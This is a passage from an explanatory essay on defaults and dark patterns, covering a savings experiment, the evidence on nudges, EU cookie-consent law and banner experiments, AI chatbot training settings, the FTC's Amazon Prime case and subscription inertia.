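Changing the rate took only a phone call, and most employees knew how to do it, so practical difficulty was not a convincing explanation either. To test whether people had forgotten, Blumenstock and colleagues sent some of them a text message giving their current rate and the number to call. Only 6 of 224 changed their contribution. A financial consultation, which included working out how much they would save at different rates, led 54 of 469 to change. This suggests that the effort of deciding mattered more than the effort of making the change.

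Still, thinking through a savings plan should not take six months. Blumenstock and colleagues explain the delay by present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and benefits. In their model, a person multiplies all future costs and benefits by a factor β. If switching has an immediate cost c and a later benefit v, switching now is worth βv − c, while switching later seems to be worth βv − βc.

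Suppose v is 10, c is 6 and β is 0.5. Switching today is worth 5 − 6 = −1, but switching tomorrow seems worth 5 − 3 = 2. The person decides to switch tomorrow, then faces the same calculation again the next day. Someone without present bias (β = 1) would switch today and gain 4. In the experiment, employees who showed more present bias in separate tests were more likely to stay on their default.

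At the end of the six months, Roshan stopped its additions and required everyone to actively choose whether to save from then on. Among employees who had started with a 0% default and no addition, 34% chose to save, although only 1% had opted in at the start. The initial figure was clearly a poor measure of how many people would save if asked. Half of those who had started on the 5% default chose to continue, compared with 40% of the others, so six months of saving seems to have made some people more willing to save.

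Blumenstock and colleagues compared five explanations for the default effect but did not include endowment, which could account for some of the effect left unexplained. Their surveys were also too imprecise to show whether employees saved more in total or merely saved less elsewhere.

### Telling people about the default

Defaults can influence people even when they are disclosed, which suggests that they do not work only by going unnoticed. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, which states the medical treatment someone would want if too ill to speak, with one option already selected. Some people learned about the default before they chose, and others learned afterwards and could revise their answers. The default continued to influence both groups. Mary Steffel and colleagues (2016) likewise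 found in a series of consumer experiments that disclosure did little to weaken defaults.

The Afghan results help explain why. Knowing that a lottery had set the default gave employees a reason not to treat it as advice, but did not make it easier to work out how much to save.

A note revealing a selfish motive, such as the train company's commission, might weaken the default more than one saying only that the company ticked the box. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults were less effective when people distrusted whoever had set them, which fits Friedman's point about trust.

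### The average effect of defaults

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was d = 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.83. For yes-or-no choices, opt-out defaults raised the share choosing the option by an average of 27 percentage points. They excluded comparisons with active choice, so this figure combines the effect of opt-out defaults in keeping people in with the effect of opt-in defaults in keeping people out.

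The results varied widely. Of the 58 effects, 46 were clearly positive, 10 were indistinguishable from zero and 2 were clearly negative. Chance accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Effects were larger in consumer decisions and smaller in environmental ones, perhaps because people have firmer views about the environment than about most products.

Two trained raters also judged how strongly each design drew on the three channels. Defaults had larger effects where the raters saw more endorsement or endowment, but the effects did not vary with the rating for effort. The experiments hardly varied friction, so this result does not show that it is harmless. Real organisations do vary it. Chile, for example, once let people refuse to be organ donors by ticking a box when they renewed their identity card, but later required a notarised statement.

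Publication bias does not seem to have inflated the average. One standard check suggested that the missing studies had larger effects than the published ones, and that adding them would raise the average to 0.80. This may be because researchers see little point in publishing another demonstration that defaults work. But Jachimowicz and colleagues warn that such checks are less reliable when effects vary this much.

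### The dispute over nudges in general

Defaults are only one kind of nudge, and the evidence for nudges as a whole is much more disputed. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43. The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *The real problem of that nudge meta-analysis* (2022) that many of the underlying studies were noisy and that journals favour statistically significant results. A small, noisy study can reach significance only if its estimate is large, so averaging hundreds of such results exaggerates the effect. Mertens and colleagues had calculated that the average would fall to 0.31 under moderate publication bias and 0.03 under severe bias, though they thought the evidence only partly supported the severe case.

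Two teams then published corrected averages of −0.01 and 0.04. One team titled its reply "No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias".

Corrections of this kind rely on inferences about what is missing from the published record. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a critique from September 2026, explains that both teams' models assumed the true effects follow a bell curve. Of the published estimates, 91% were positive, with many close to zero and a few very large. That looks like the right half of a bell curve centred near zero, so the models imply that a matching left half exists and that researchers didn't publish it. But the same pattern would also appear if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones and hardly any had negative ones. The published results alone can't show which explanation is right.

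The critique also notes that neither team reported how widely the true effects varied in its model. The standard deviations were about 0.5 and 0.3, so many nudges would have substantial effects even if the average effect were zero. Using a method that uses only positive results and does not assume a bell curve, the critique estimates their average true effect at 0.37 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60).

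This estimate does not support the claim that nudges work on average. If true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive ones would still average about 0.4. The criticism does show that "no evidence for nudging" was too strong, but a government choosing an untested nudge cannot know in advance that its effect will be positive.

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, reject both the original average and the corrected ones. Among the food studies in Mertens and colleagues' analysis, the largest effect (d = 3.08) came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when they got bigger portions. The smallest (d = −0.24) came from listing vegetarian dishes in a separate section of a menu. The average of these two effects, 1.42, would not help anyone plan a menu or choose a portion size. Simmons and colleagues also find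 a true average of zero implausible, because nudges that backfire would have to cancel out the large effects of defaults and similar interventions.

Some nudges need to work only once. The psychologist David Yeager, whom Gelman quotes, notes that defaults can produce effects of around d = 1 on one-off choices. Messages meant to change a repeated behaviour, such as saving electricity or going to the gym, tend to produce effects between 0.02 and 0.15 in large, rigorous trials.

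A 2025 synthesis pooled 14 meta-analyses of nudges, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. According to Stehlík's (2025) summary in *Signal vs. Noise*, the average effect was small and positive, but indistinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias. The researchers found no reliable way to predict where nudges would work, and rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality. Pooling meta-analyses adds data, but it doesn't correct flaws in the underlying studies, and it mixes even more kinds of intervention.

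Better evidence of exaggeration comes from trials run by government "nudge units". Choi and colleagues cite an analysis by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who found smaller effects in these trials than in studies published in academic journals and attributed 60–70% of the difference to publication bias. Their comparison excluded defaults, however.

### What remains of the default effect

The case for defaults does not depend on any of these averages. Publication bias can't turn small effects into a rise in participation from 37% to 86% at a company with thousands of employees, and the Afghan experiment, which used random assignment, found a rise of 40 percentage points. At three of the firms that Choi and colleagues studied, automatic enrolment raised participation by 72, 30 and 64 points.

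Defaults can also affect what people buy. Madrian and Shea describe a natural comparison between New Jersey and Pennsylvania, which both let drivers pay less for car insurance if they accepted a limited right to sue. In New Jersey, where the limited right was the default, 20% of policies included the full right, compared with 75% in Pennsylvania, where the full right was the default. The two states differ in other ways, but probably not enough to explain such a gap.

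People will not accept every default. In *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a pension plan that took 12% of employees' income unless they chose otherwise. After a year, only 25% were still contributing at that rate. A default that costs people a noticeable amount every month gives them a good reason to overcome their inertia.

A £6 insurance policy on a train ticket gives them much less reason. It is also a consumer purchase, the type of decision where Jachimowicz and colleagues found the largest effects. And the train company has its £6 as soon as the buyer pays, while a pension default has to last through years of job changes and withdrawals before it produces any retirement income.

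## Consent to tracking: cookie banners and data settings

Like the train company with its insurance, a website can get a visitor's consent to tracking with a single click. It usually asks through a cookie banner, a notice about the small files (cookies) that the site stores on the visitor's device. Some cookies keep a login or shopping basket working, while others let advertisers recognise the same person across many sites. A designer can tick the consent boxes in advance, put refusal behind an extra click, or replace two buttons with a long list of companies. Researchers can test each of these designs on real browsing by using software to assign them to visitors at random.

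### What EU law counts as consent

The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 originally allowed websites to store cookies if they informed users and let them refuse. According to The Capitol Forum's *EU Cookie Banner Cleanup Plan Faces Conflicting Pushback*, a 2009 revision required opt-in consent for all but "strictly necessary" cookies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, set a stricter standard for consent, which must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative act.

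*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) sets out what the law requires of a cookie banner. Scrolling on doesn't count as consent. Users must be able to agree to each purpose separately, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Regulators also object to banners that offer "accept" on the first page but put "reject" on a later one.

The leading judgment on pre-ticked boxes concerns Planet49, which ran an online lottery. Its entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to advertising cookies, and the German federation of consumer organisations took the company to court. On 1 October 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a box the user must untick to refuse does not give valid consent, as Etteldorf (2019) reports in *Users must actively consent to cookies*. Someone who leaves the tick in place may not have read the text beside it,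 or even noticed the box. Pressing the entry button showed only that the person wanted to enter the lottery. The law firm HSF Kramer (2019) notes that the ruling applies whether or not the cookies contain personal data, and that sites must also say how long cookies last and whether third parties can use them.

The Afghan savings experiment also showed that inaction is a poor guide to what people want. EU law places the burden of that uncertainty on the website, which cannot treat a user's inaction as consent to tracking.

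Few websites followed these rules at the time. In September 2019, just before the judgment, Nouwens and colleagues scanned the 10,000 most popular sites in the UK and collected the banners of 680 that used one of five common consent tools. About 56% ticked optional boxes in advance, and half had no button to refuse everything. Only 11.8% met three minimum conditions: an explicit act of consent, refusal as easy as acceptance, and no pre-ticked boxes.

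### Ticked and empty boxes on a live website

Between November 2018 and March 2019, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, showed cookie banners to 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one of their three experiments, about 36,000 visitors saw one of nine designs. Some designs had a box for each category of cookies, such as analytics or marketing, and others had a box for each company. Around 30% of mobile visitors and 10% of desktop visitors accepted everything when the boxes were ticked in advance, compared with fewer than 0.1% of visitors when the boxes were empty.

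In the same experiment, the gap was wider among visitors who either accepted or declined every category. Of these, 83.55% accepted when the category boxes were already ticked, and 0.16% accepted when the boxes were empty. These figures leave out the many visitors who ignored the banner, so they overstate how much tracking a site would gain from ticking the boxes in advance.

The same button submitted the boxes whether or not the visitor had changed them, so a visitor who only wanted to close the banner would consent or refuse depending on how the site had preset them. Many visitors seem to have wanted only to close it. Of 61 survey respondents who had clicked a banner, 44 said it was distracting them from the site, and 11 said they wanted to protect their privacy. However, only 110 people answered the survey, and they chose to take part.

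Logs from Cookiebot, which supplies banners to other companies, showed a similar gap across 2,000 websites. Acceptance was 98.8% with pre-ticked boxes and 5.6% with empty ones. The websites chose their own designs, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Highlighting the "accept" button had less effect than pre-ticking the boxes. On a banner with only an "accept" button, highlighting it raised the click rate from 39% to 51% on mobile devices and from 21% to 27% on desktops. A link to the privacy policy had no significant effect.

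Utz and colleagues also found that visitors were more likely to decline when a banner offered more choices. But the banners they compared differed in their defaults as well as in the number of options. A banner with two plain buttons has no default answer, whereas a visitor who submits an untouched list of empty boxes refuses everything.

### Removing the refusal button and adding detail

Nouwens and colleagues tested friction more directly. They recruited 40 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited. Each participant answered each of eight pop-up designs four times, which gave 1,280 answers.

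When the "reject all" button was removed from the first page, consent rose by 22 percentage points for pop-ups that blocked the page and by 23 points for banners that did not. Participants could still refuse by following a link to more options, but 93% of their interactions stayed on the first page. Some later said that the pop-up had forced them to accept, so the extra click may have led them to believe, wrongly, that they could not refuse.

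In a second experiment, Nouwens and colleagues put more detailed choices on the banner's first page. Consent fell by 9 percentage points when they listed the purposes of tracking, by 20 when they listed the companies involved, and by 12 when they listed both. The longest list did not have the largest effect, so the number of options alone does not seem to explain the drop. The company names, which the team had copied from real banners, may have mattered more because they included obscure foreign firms and strings of gibberish.

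Only 17 of the 1,280 answers used the detailed controls to accept some purposes or companies and not others. The extra options seem to have worked mainly as a warning, or as another way to refuse, since every switch was off by default. A long list can therefore protect privacy when leaving it untouched means refusal, which is the reverse of the train company's situation.

The sample was very small, and most participants were young and had a university degree. The size of the effect is therefore much less certain than its direction.

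### Six banners during a week of browsing

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a larger test with 563 American Chrome users. A browser extension showed participants one of six banners, chosen at random, whenever they visited a new website, and passed their choice on to the site where it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned sites and then browsed as usual for a week.

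The baseline banner offered settings, "accept all" and "reject all" with equal prominence. During ordinary browsing, 61% of answers to it accepted everything, 14% rejected everything, and 22% closed the banner with the X in the corner. The other designs changed these shares as follows, in percentage points:

| Design | Accept all | Reject all | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reject all" hidden behind settings | +5.4 | −9.4 | +1.9 |
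| "Accept all" hidden behind settings | −42.7 | +8.6 | +30.2 |
| "Accept all" moved to the top | +3.8 | −0.1 | −4.1 |
| "Accept all" at the top, other buttons grey | +3.1 | −1.6 | −2.0 |
| "Reject all" moved to the top | +0.4 | +2.0 | −2.3 |

Hiding an option cut its use by about two-thirds, whichever option it was. The order and colour of the options had little effect. On the 20 assigned sites, where people were probably paying more attention, hiding "reject all" cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points and raised acceptance by 8.3. The rise in acceptance was well below the 22 points in the smaller study, perhaps because these participants could click a visible X to close the banner.

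The design that hid "reject all" also put "accept all" at the top. When Farronato and colleagues separated the two changes, they found that hiding "reject all" during ordinary browsing mainly made people more likely to close the banner with the X (by 6 percentage points). Acceptance rose by only 1.7 points, which is within the range of chance. On most American websites, closing the banner leaves tracking on, but 52% of participants believed that closing it meant refusing, and only 22% believed that it meant accepting.

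Hiding the "reject all" button adds friction that moves people away from it, and the default then allows the site to track many of those who close the banner instead. A site that treated closing the banner as refusal would gain much less from hiding the button. A firm that knowingly relies on users' mistaken belief that closing the banner means refusing also comes close to manipulation as trickery.

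### The cost of answering again and again

Participants spent an average of 7.3 seconds on the baseline banner while browsing. They visited about 53 different sites a week, so a banner on every site would take about six and a half minutes. Farronato and colleagues value that time at about $4 a week, based on the average American wage of $36 an hour. Opening the settings menu added 4 seconds each time.

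They then estimated what users would gain from different rules. Their model infers from people's choices how much they value sharing data, refusing or customising, and converts this into dollars using the time that an extra click takes and each participant's income. It also corrects for mistakes, so a person who closes a banner in the belief that this refuses cookies gets the value of what the site really does. The model sorts users into acceptors (45%), rejectors (18%) and "discerners" (37%), who mostly accept but are more willing to adjust the settings. The table gives the estimated weekly gain per user over the usual American banner, which hides refusal and treats closing as acceptance:

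| Rule | All users | Acceptors | Rejectors | Discerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All options visible, closing refuses | $0.55 | −$0.03 | $3.54 | −$0.15 |
| All options visible, closing accepts | $0.62 | $0.23 | $2.51 | $0.20 |
| The same, and users know it | $0.86 | $0.41 | $3.23 | $0.30 |
| One setting in the browser for all sites | $4.60 | $4.25 | $7.66 | $3.58 |

Farronato and colleagues call the second rule the best banner if users keep their present beliefs. It beats the first, which they describe as the European norm, by 7 cents a week, a difference too small to rely on heavily given the assumptions behind it. The gain also comes from outvoting the rejectors, who lose about a dollar. If the law treats consent as each person's own decision, there is good reason not to make that trade.

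The gain from a browser setting is far larger, and nearly all of it comes from saved time. Even discerners come out ahead, although they give up the chance to treat sites differently. A banner would do as well only if it took 0.64 seconds. The dollar figures depend on valuing a few seconds of browsing like paid work, but participants' preferences also support a browser setting. About 62% preferred a tool that would answer every banner for them, and 13% preferred to answer site by site.

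The evidence so far that repeated requests waste people's time is much stronger than the evidence that they change people's answers by wearing down their resistance. Farronato and colleagues showed half of their participants a banner at most every 10 minutes and the other half at most every 60 minutes. The first group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the second on 30%, but they accepted, refused and closed them at similar rates. Both groups closed more banners as the week went on, but they may simply have been losing interest in the study. The test could also have missed fatigue that sets in after years of banners.

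### Do most users simply not care?

A defender of the banners could reply that people who click "accept" without reading have no strong preference that a banner could thwart. The experiments give this some support. Most of Farronato and colleagues' participants accepted cookies even when refusing was just as easy, and their most common reason was that they trusted the website. In Nouwens and colleagues' study, the participants who always accepted said they didn't care much about privacy and wanted the window to go away.

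But users can care about tracking without caring about any one banner. Suppose that refusing is worth 3 cents to a user on each site, but takes 4 seconds longer than accepting, which costs 4 cents at $36 an hour. The user will sensibly accept every time, and over 53 sites a week will give up $1.59. A single setting to refuse tracking on every site would be worth using within the first week, even if it took a full minute to find, at a cost of 60 cents. When each site asks separately, data on users' choices won't show a preference this small.

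Acceptance can also hide more specific objections. Among the few people in Farronato and colleagues' study who accepted only some cookies, 83% allowed those for preferences and functionality, but only 7% allowed those for selecting and delivering advertisements. In Utz and colleagues' survey, 28 of 94 people expected that declining would keep them out of the website. Any users who really are indifferent lose nothing if the boxes start empty, so their indifference doesn't justify ticking them in advance.

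### Plans to change the EU's rules

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new cookie rules as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Commissioner Michael McGrath said, in remarks reported by RTÉ, that users would be able to refuse cookies with one click and that websites would have to respect their choice for six months. Article 88b of the proposal would also have browsers send users' choices to websites automatically. Heer (2026) notes in *E.U. Privacy Organizations Launch Initiative to Kill Cookie Consent Banners* that the original text seemed to let media companies ignore this signal.

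The package would also bring the rules on personal data stored on devices, now split between the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR, into a single framework, according to Freshfields' *How the EU Commission's Digital Omnibus could reshape cookie compliance in Europe*. Consent would remain the main condition for access to a user's device. The lawyers Schöttle and Calabro (2025), in *Digital Omnibus reshapes EU cookie rules but leaves banner fatigue largely intact*, expect the exemptions to be too narrow to end cookie banners.

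Google argued for deleting Article 88b, calling browser signals a "proven-failed architecture". On 18 June 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed the article from its version of the text. The decision then lay with the European Parliament (Rijo, 2026, *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix*). In September, 19 digital rights groups published an open letter supporting the Commission's plan. The governments wanted to postpone the plan, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

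If the American estimates hold in Europe, the Council has removed the most valuable part. Remembering an answer for six months saves people time on sites they revisit, but they still have to answer on every new site.

On 11 November 2026, alongside its planned Digital Fairness Act, the Commission published a second proposal, a directive to simplify consumer protection rules that would also amend the ePrivacy Directive. Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions on it, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). On 23 November, *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* (Duball, 2026) described the Commission as still working through the wider changes with both institutions. Until they agree, the existing consent rules and the Planet49 judgment continue to apply.

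### Training on conversations with AI chatbots

AI companies choose a similar default when they decide whether to train their models on what users type. In 2025 the personal version of OpenAI's ChatGPT had a switch labelled "Improve the model for everyone", which was on unless the user turned it off in the settings. OpenAI said on its help pages that training on conversations makes its models better, and that it did not train on business customers' data by default. Google's Gemini had a comparable setting for adults, also on by default, which Google renamed "Keep Activity" that year. Google also offered temporary chats that it would not use for training.

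Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, changed its default in the same year. Until then it had generally not trained on consumers' conversations unless they agreed. On 28 August 2025 it announced that users of its free and paid personal plans would have to choose whether to allow training. Existing users saw a pop-up about updated terms, with a large "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, a switch to allow training that was already set to on. Anthropic said that the data would improve its models' safety and skills, and that users could change the setting at any time. It would keep data for up to five years if users allowed training, and for 30 days if they did not.

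Anthropic described this as giving users a choice, and users did have to respond to keep using Claude. But because the switch was already on, a user who pressed "Accept" to get back to work agreed to training without making an active choice, much as visitors in Utz and colleagues' study agreed to whatever the boxes showed. The lottery players in the Planet49 case had also pressed a button. The judgment in that case doesn't settle whether such a switch is lawful in the EU, because consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data.

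These settings avoid the repeated decisions that are the main drawback of cookie banners, because one answer covers every later conversation. A hasty answer therefore matters more. A browser-wide cookie setting would have the same weakness, and Farronato and colleagues' large estimate of its benefit assumes that nobody designs the setting to steer the user.

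## Amazon Prime: easy sign-up and difficult cancellation

Like the chatbot settings, a subscription stays in effect after a single choice, but it also keeps charging the customer. Amazon Prime, which bundles fast delivery with video, music and other benefits, costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year in the United States. About 196 million Americans lived in households with a membership in March 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*.

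In June 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon for enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel. It later added three Amazon executives as defendants. The FTC relied mainly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA), which covers online sales where the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to pay. The seller must clearly disclose the terms before obtaining billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

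### The enrolment screens

Most people joined Prime while buying something else. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a checkout, in use until 2022, where customers first chose a delivery speed. Amazon had already selected "FREE Same-Day Delivery with a free trial of Amazon Prime". Leaving this option selected did not complete the enrolment, as Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington noted in his *Order* (2025). Customers who did so went to a payment page and then to one where they had to accept or decline the trial.

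Customers who chose ordinary delivery saw a similar page before they could pay. In one version, a large orange button labelled "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" sat on top of a grey box about the free trial. The only other way to continue was a small blue link labelled "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The price and the automatic renewal appeared in small print at the bottom. Pressing the orange button started a Prime trial even if the customer then abandoned the purchase.

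Shoppers who had declined every earlier offer could see another on the final page, where a button to try Prime came with the words "No commitment. Cancel anytime." The order total excluded the membership price because the first charge would come after the trial.

Of the sign-up screens, only the one with the preselected delivery option used a default in the strict sense, because the others required a click. But a customer who mistook the orange button for the next step of the checkout agreed to Prime without meaning to, much as visitors to the German shopping site agreed to cookies by pressing the button that closed the banner. After the trial, renewal is the default, so Amazon charges customers who have not cancelled.

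### The cancellation route called Iliad

Amazon named its cancellation process Iliad, after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. It introduced the process in 2016 and kept it largely unchanged in the United States until the spring of 2023. The FTC counted four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel on a desktop computer, compared with one or two clicks to join. On a phone, the process took at least eight pages and eight clicks.

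Customers first had to find their membership page, called Prime Central, which was the eleventh item in the third column of a drop-down menu. The route then ran as follows:

| Page | What it showed | How to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Central | A closed "Manage Membership" menu with options to share benefits, get a reminder before renewal or end the membership | Open the menu and press "End Membership" |
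| Marketing page | The customer's past use of Prime, with links to deals, videos and music | Press "Continue to Cancel", not "Remind Me Later" or "Keep My Benefits" |
| Offer page | Annual billing, discounts for students and people on government assistance, and a warning about lost offers | Press "Continue to Cancel" again |
| Cancel page | Buttons to get a reminder, keep the membership, pause it, end it on the renewal date or end it now | Press one of the two "End" buttons |

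Cancelling took six clicks, including the one that opened Prime Central. Most other links and buttons took the customer out of the process without ending the membership.

Only one of the five buttons on the last page cancelled immediately, but another ended the membership on the renewal date and so also stopped future charges. The FTC emphasised the first fact, which makes the page sound worse than it was. The wording of the earlier buttons is a more serious problem. Clicking "End Membership" did not end the membership, and until October 2022 the button on the marketing page said "Cancel My Benefits" or something similar, although two more pages followed. Amazon had changed that label to "Continue to Cancel" in Europe in 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns. According to the FTC, an internal Amazon working group had found that some customers left Iliad early because they thought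 they had already cancelled.

### What happened to sign-ups and cancellations

Cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad, according to internal documents that Insider obtained in 2022 and Vice later described. This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so other changes to Prime may explain part of the fall. Some people may also have stayed because the offer page told them about a discount they wanted.

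The public version of the complaint omits the share of customers who started to cancel Prime and did not finish. However, the FTC gave the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington evidence that many of them used no Prime benefits in the next 90 days. It also had evidence that those who failed to cancel had not pressed a button to keep their membership. Customers persuaded by the marketing page would probably have used Prime, so persuasion is a poor explanation for this group.

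In 2018, Amazon also tested enrolment pages with a button saying "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a plain "No Thanks" link and a more visible price. The FTC alleged that Amazon dropped these changes because they reduced sign-ups. At a meeting in June 2019, Amazon executive Russell Grandinetti allegedly told staff to improve the pages only "while not hurting signups". Amazon introduced clearer pages in September 2020 but, according to the complaint, reversed the changes once it became clear that they would make Prime miss its financial targets.

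The complaint does not give the size of these drops either. But a clearer label should hardly deter anyone who wants Prime, so most of the lost sign-ups probably came from people who had misunderstood the old button or had not wanted to pay. If the FTC's account is accurate, Amazon had better evidence of its customers' confusion than any outside researcher. Even if the company had not set out to create a confusing design, it could keep one by rejecting every change that lowered sign-ups.

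### Amazon's defence and the judge's findings

Amazon called the FTC's claims false. Several employees testified that only a small number of customers joined by accident, and none of the three executives believed the screens were deceptive. Amazon presented expert evidence that shoppers understand a coloured button beside a "No Thanks" link, that other digital subscriptions use similar designs, and that customers can readily find and complete Iliad, its online cancellation process. It also pointed out that people could cancel by phone, chat or email, or through a help page. The FTC replied that customers hardly ever used these methods.

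On 17 September 2025 Chun decided part of the dispute. Amazon had argued that the law on treating silence as acceptance did not apply to Prime, because customers accept only once, by pressing a button. Chun disagreed because Amazon treats a member's silence at each renewal as continuing acceptance. He also found that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, and ruled that two of the executives, Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, would be personally liable for any violations that the FTC proved against the company.

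Chun left the main questions about manipulation to a jury, including whether the disclosures were clear, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether Iliad was simple. He adopted Amazon's definition of "simple" as "readily understood or performed", but held that a reasonable jury could decide either way.

The trial began on 22 September, and the parties settled on its fourth day, before the jury reached a verdict, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The only violation the court established therefore concerns the order in which Amazon asked for payment details and disclosed its terms, not the orange button or the cancellation pages.

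This allows us to judge the two designs separately. Someone who presses "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping" without realising that it starts a subscription has a false belief, so the trickery account of manipulation fits well. Much of Iliad was friction that customers could see, which the trickery account does not cover. In the search model from the first section, this friction raised the cost c of leaving. But a button marked "End Membership" that leads to an advertisement also involves trickery, especially for customers who stop there and think they have cancelled.

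### The settlement and the refunds of 2026

Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion for customers. Under the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), Amazon neither admitted nor denied the allegations, apart from a few facts stated in the order. Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing but must comply with the order's terms for three years.

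The order sets detailed rules for the enrolment screens. Amazon must provide a clear button or option to decline, which can't be worded like "no thanks, I don't want free shipping". The sign-up button must mention Prime, and the page must state the price and the automatic renewal. The cancellation terms are more general. Customers must be able to cancel through the medium they used to join, by a method that is not "difficult, costly, confusing, or time consuming".

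Amazon said these terms largely matched its existing process, California Insider reported. Amazon had shortened Iliad in 2023, just before the lawsuit, but the FTC complained at the time that cancelling still took five clicks on a desktop and six on a phone, according to MediaPost. The order sets no maximum number of clicks, so Amazon and the FTC could still disagree about whether a process that long is simple.

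Some customers originally had to claim their refunds. Amazon had to automatically repay membership fees, up to $51, to people who had joined through the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in any year. Others who had joined through those screens, or who had tried and failed to cancel, could submit a claim if they had used no more than ten benefits in any year. Any money left over would go back to Amazon.

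Claims closed on 27 July 2026. In September, the court approved a revised order that raised the maximum payment to $200 and made all remaining payments automatic from 1 October (Levine, 2026, *Amazon Prime Settlement Deadline Passed*). The FTC had estimated that the case affected 35 million people (Greene, 2026, *How to File a Claim in the $2.5 Billion Amazon Prime Settlement*). Paying each of them $51 would have cost nearly $1.8 billion, more than the whole fund, so the higher maximum implies that much of the money was still unspent.

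The revision made payment the default for people who had not filed a claim. Some friction remains, because recipients must accept a payment within 60 days or it may expire (Money Talks News, *Is Amazon Still Sending FTC Refunds to Prime Customers?*, 2026).

### Testing the designs one at a time

Amazon's pages combined so many techniques that the case can't show which ones mattered most. The legal scholars Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) tested several of them in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*. They offered American survey participants an identity-protection service that would be free at first and then charge a monthly fee. Participants did not know that the service was fictitious.

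In the neutral version, participants could accept or decline, and 11% accepted. A mild version preselected acceptance, labelled it "recommended", and replaced the decline button with one for "other options". Participants who chose that button then had to select a statement that they did not want to protect their data. Acceptance rose to 26%. In an aggressive version, people who still refused had to view screens about identity theft, with a timer that stopped them from moving on, and then answer a confusingly worded question. Acceptance reached 42%.

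The aggressive version made participants angry, and many more of them quit. The mild version provoked no comparable backlash. A company that wants to keep its customers' goodwill may therefore do better with mild pressure, which is also harder for a regulator to spot. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version than better educated ones.

A second experiment tested the techniques separately. Hiding the cost in less visible text roughly doubled acceptance. Trick questions and obstruction, meaning extra steps to refuse, also worked well. Guilt-inducing wording and claims that other people had signed up had moderate effects, and urging people to act immediately had no effect. This suggests that the small print about Prime's price may have mattered more than the link on the same page about not wanting free shipping.

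In their second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz also varied the price of the service, setting it at either $8.99 or $38.99 a month. When they used dark patterns, the higher price did not make people noticeably less likely to accept, although a fourfold increase should put off buyers who respond to value. However, the participants were taking a survey and did not have to enter a card number, and some may have planned to deal with the fee later. Amazon's customers were spending real money, but many had already saved their card details, so accepting Prime took just as little effort.

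### How much inertia is worth to a seller

People can keep paying for a subscription after they stop wanting it, even if they knowingly signed up. Suppose a member no longer wants a $14.99 monthly service and has a one-in-five chance each month of cancelling before the next charge. That member will pay four unwanted charges on average, or about $60. If a difficult cancellation process halves the chance to one in ten, the average rises to nine charges, or about $135.

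*Selling Subscriptions*, by the economists Liran Einav, Benjamin Klopack and Neale Mahoney, estimates the value of this inertia from payment card records for ten popular services. When a bank replaces an expired or lost card, the subscriber often has to enter the new number to keep a service, so renewal temporarily requires an active choice. Cancellations rose sharply in the months when cards were replaced, which means many people had been paying for subscriptions they would not renew when asked.

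Einav and colleagues then used a model to compare the services' revenue with what they would earn if customers reconsidered every renewal. They estimated that inattention increased revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service. These estimates would be too high if some people who want a service let it lapse because entering a new card is a nuisance, as may happen. The test does not depend on a difficult cancellation page, because a subscriber who has forgotten about a service will go on paying for it even if one click would end it.

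### Do customers see it coming?

Customers who know they are likely to forget to cancel can avoid subscriptions that renew by default. If enough of them do, the seller loses sign-ups while gaining payments from those who forget. Klaus Miller, Navdeep Sahni and Avner Strulov-Shlain tested this in a field experiment with a large European newspaper (*Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*). They randomly offered readers a cheap or free trial that either turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, or ended unless the reader chose to subscribe.

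Many more of the readers who took the trial were paying when it ended if it renewed automatically, which is the default effect that sellers hope for. But automatic renewal reduced the number of readers who took the trial by between 24% and 36%. Readers who had received that offer were about 10% less likely to subscribe at all over the following two years.

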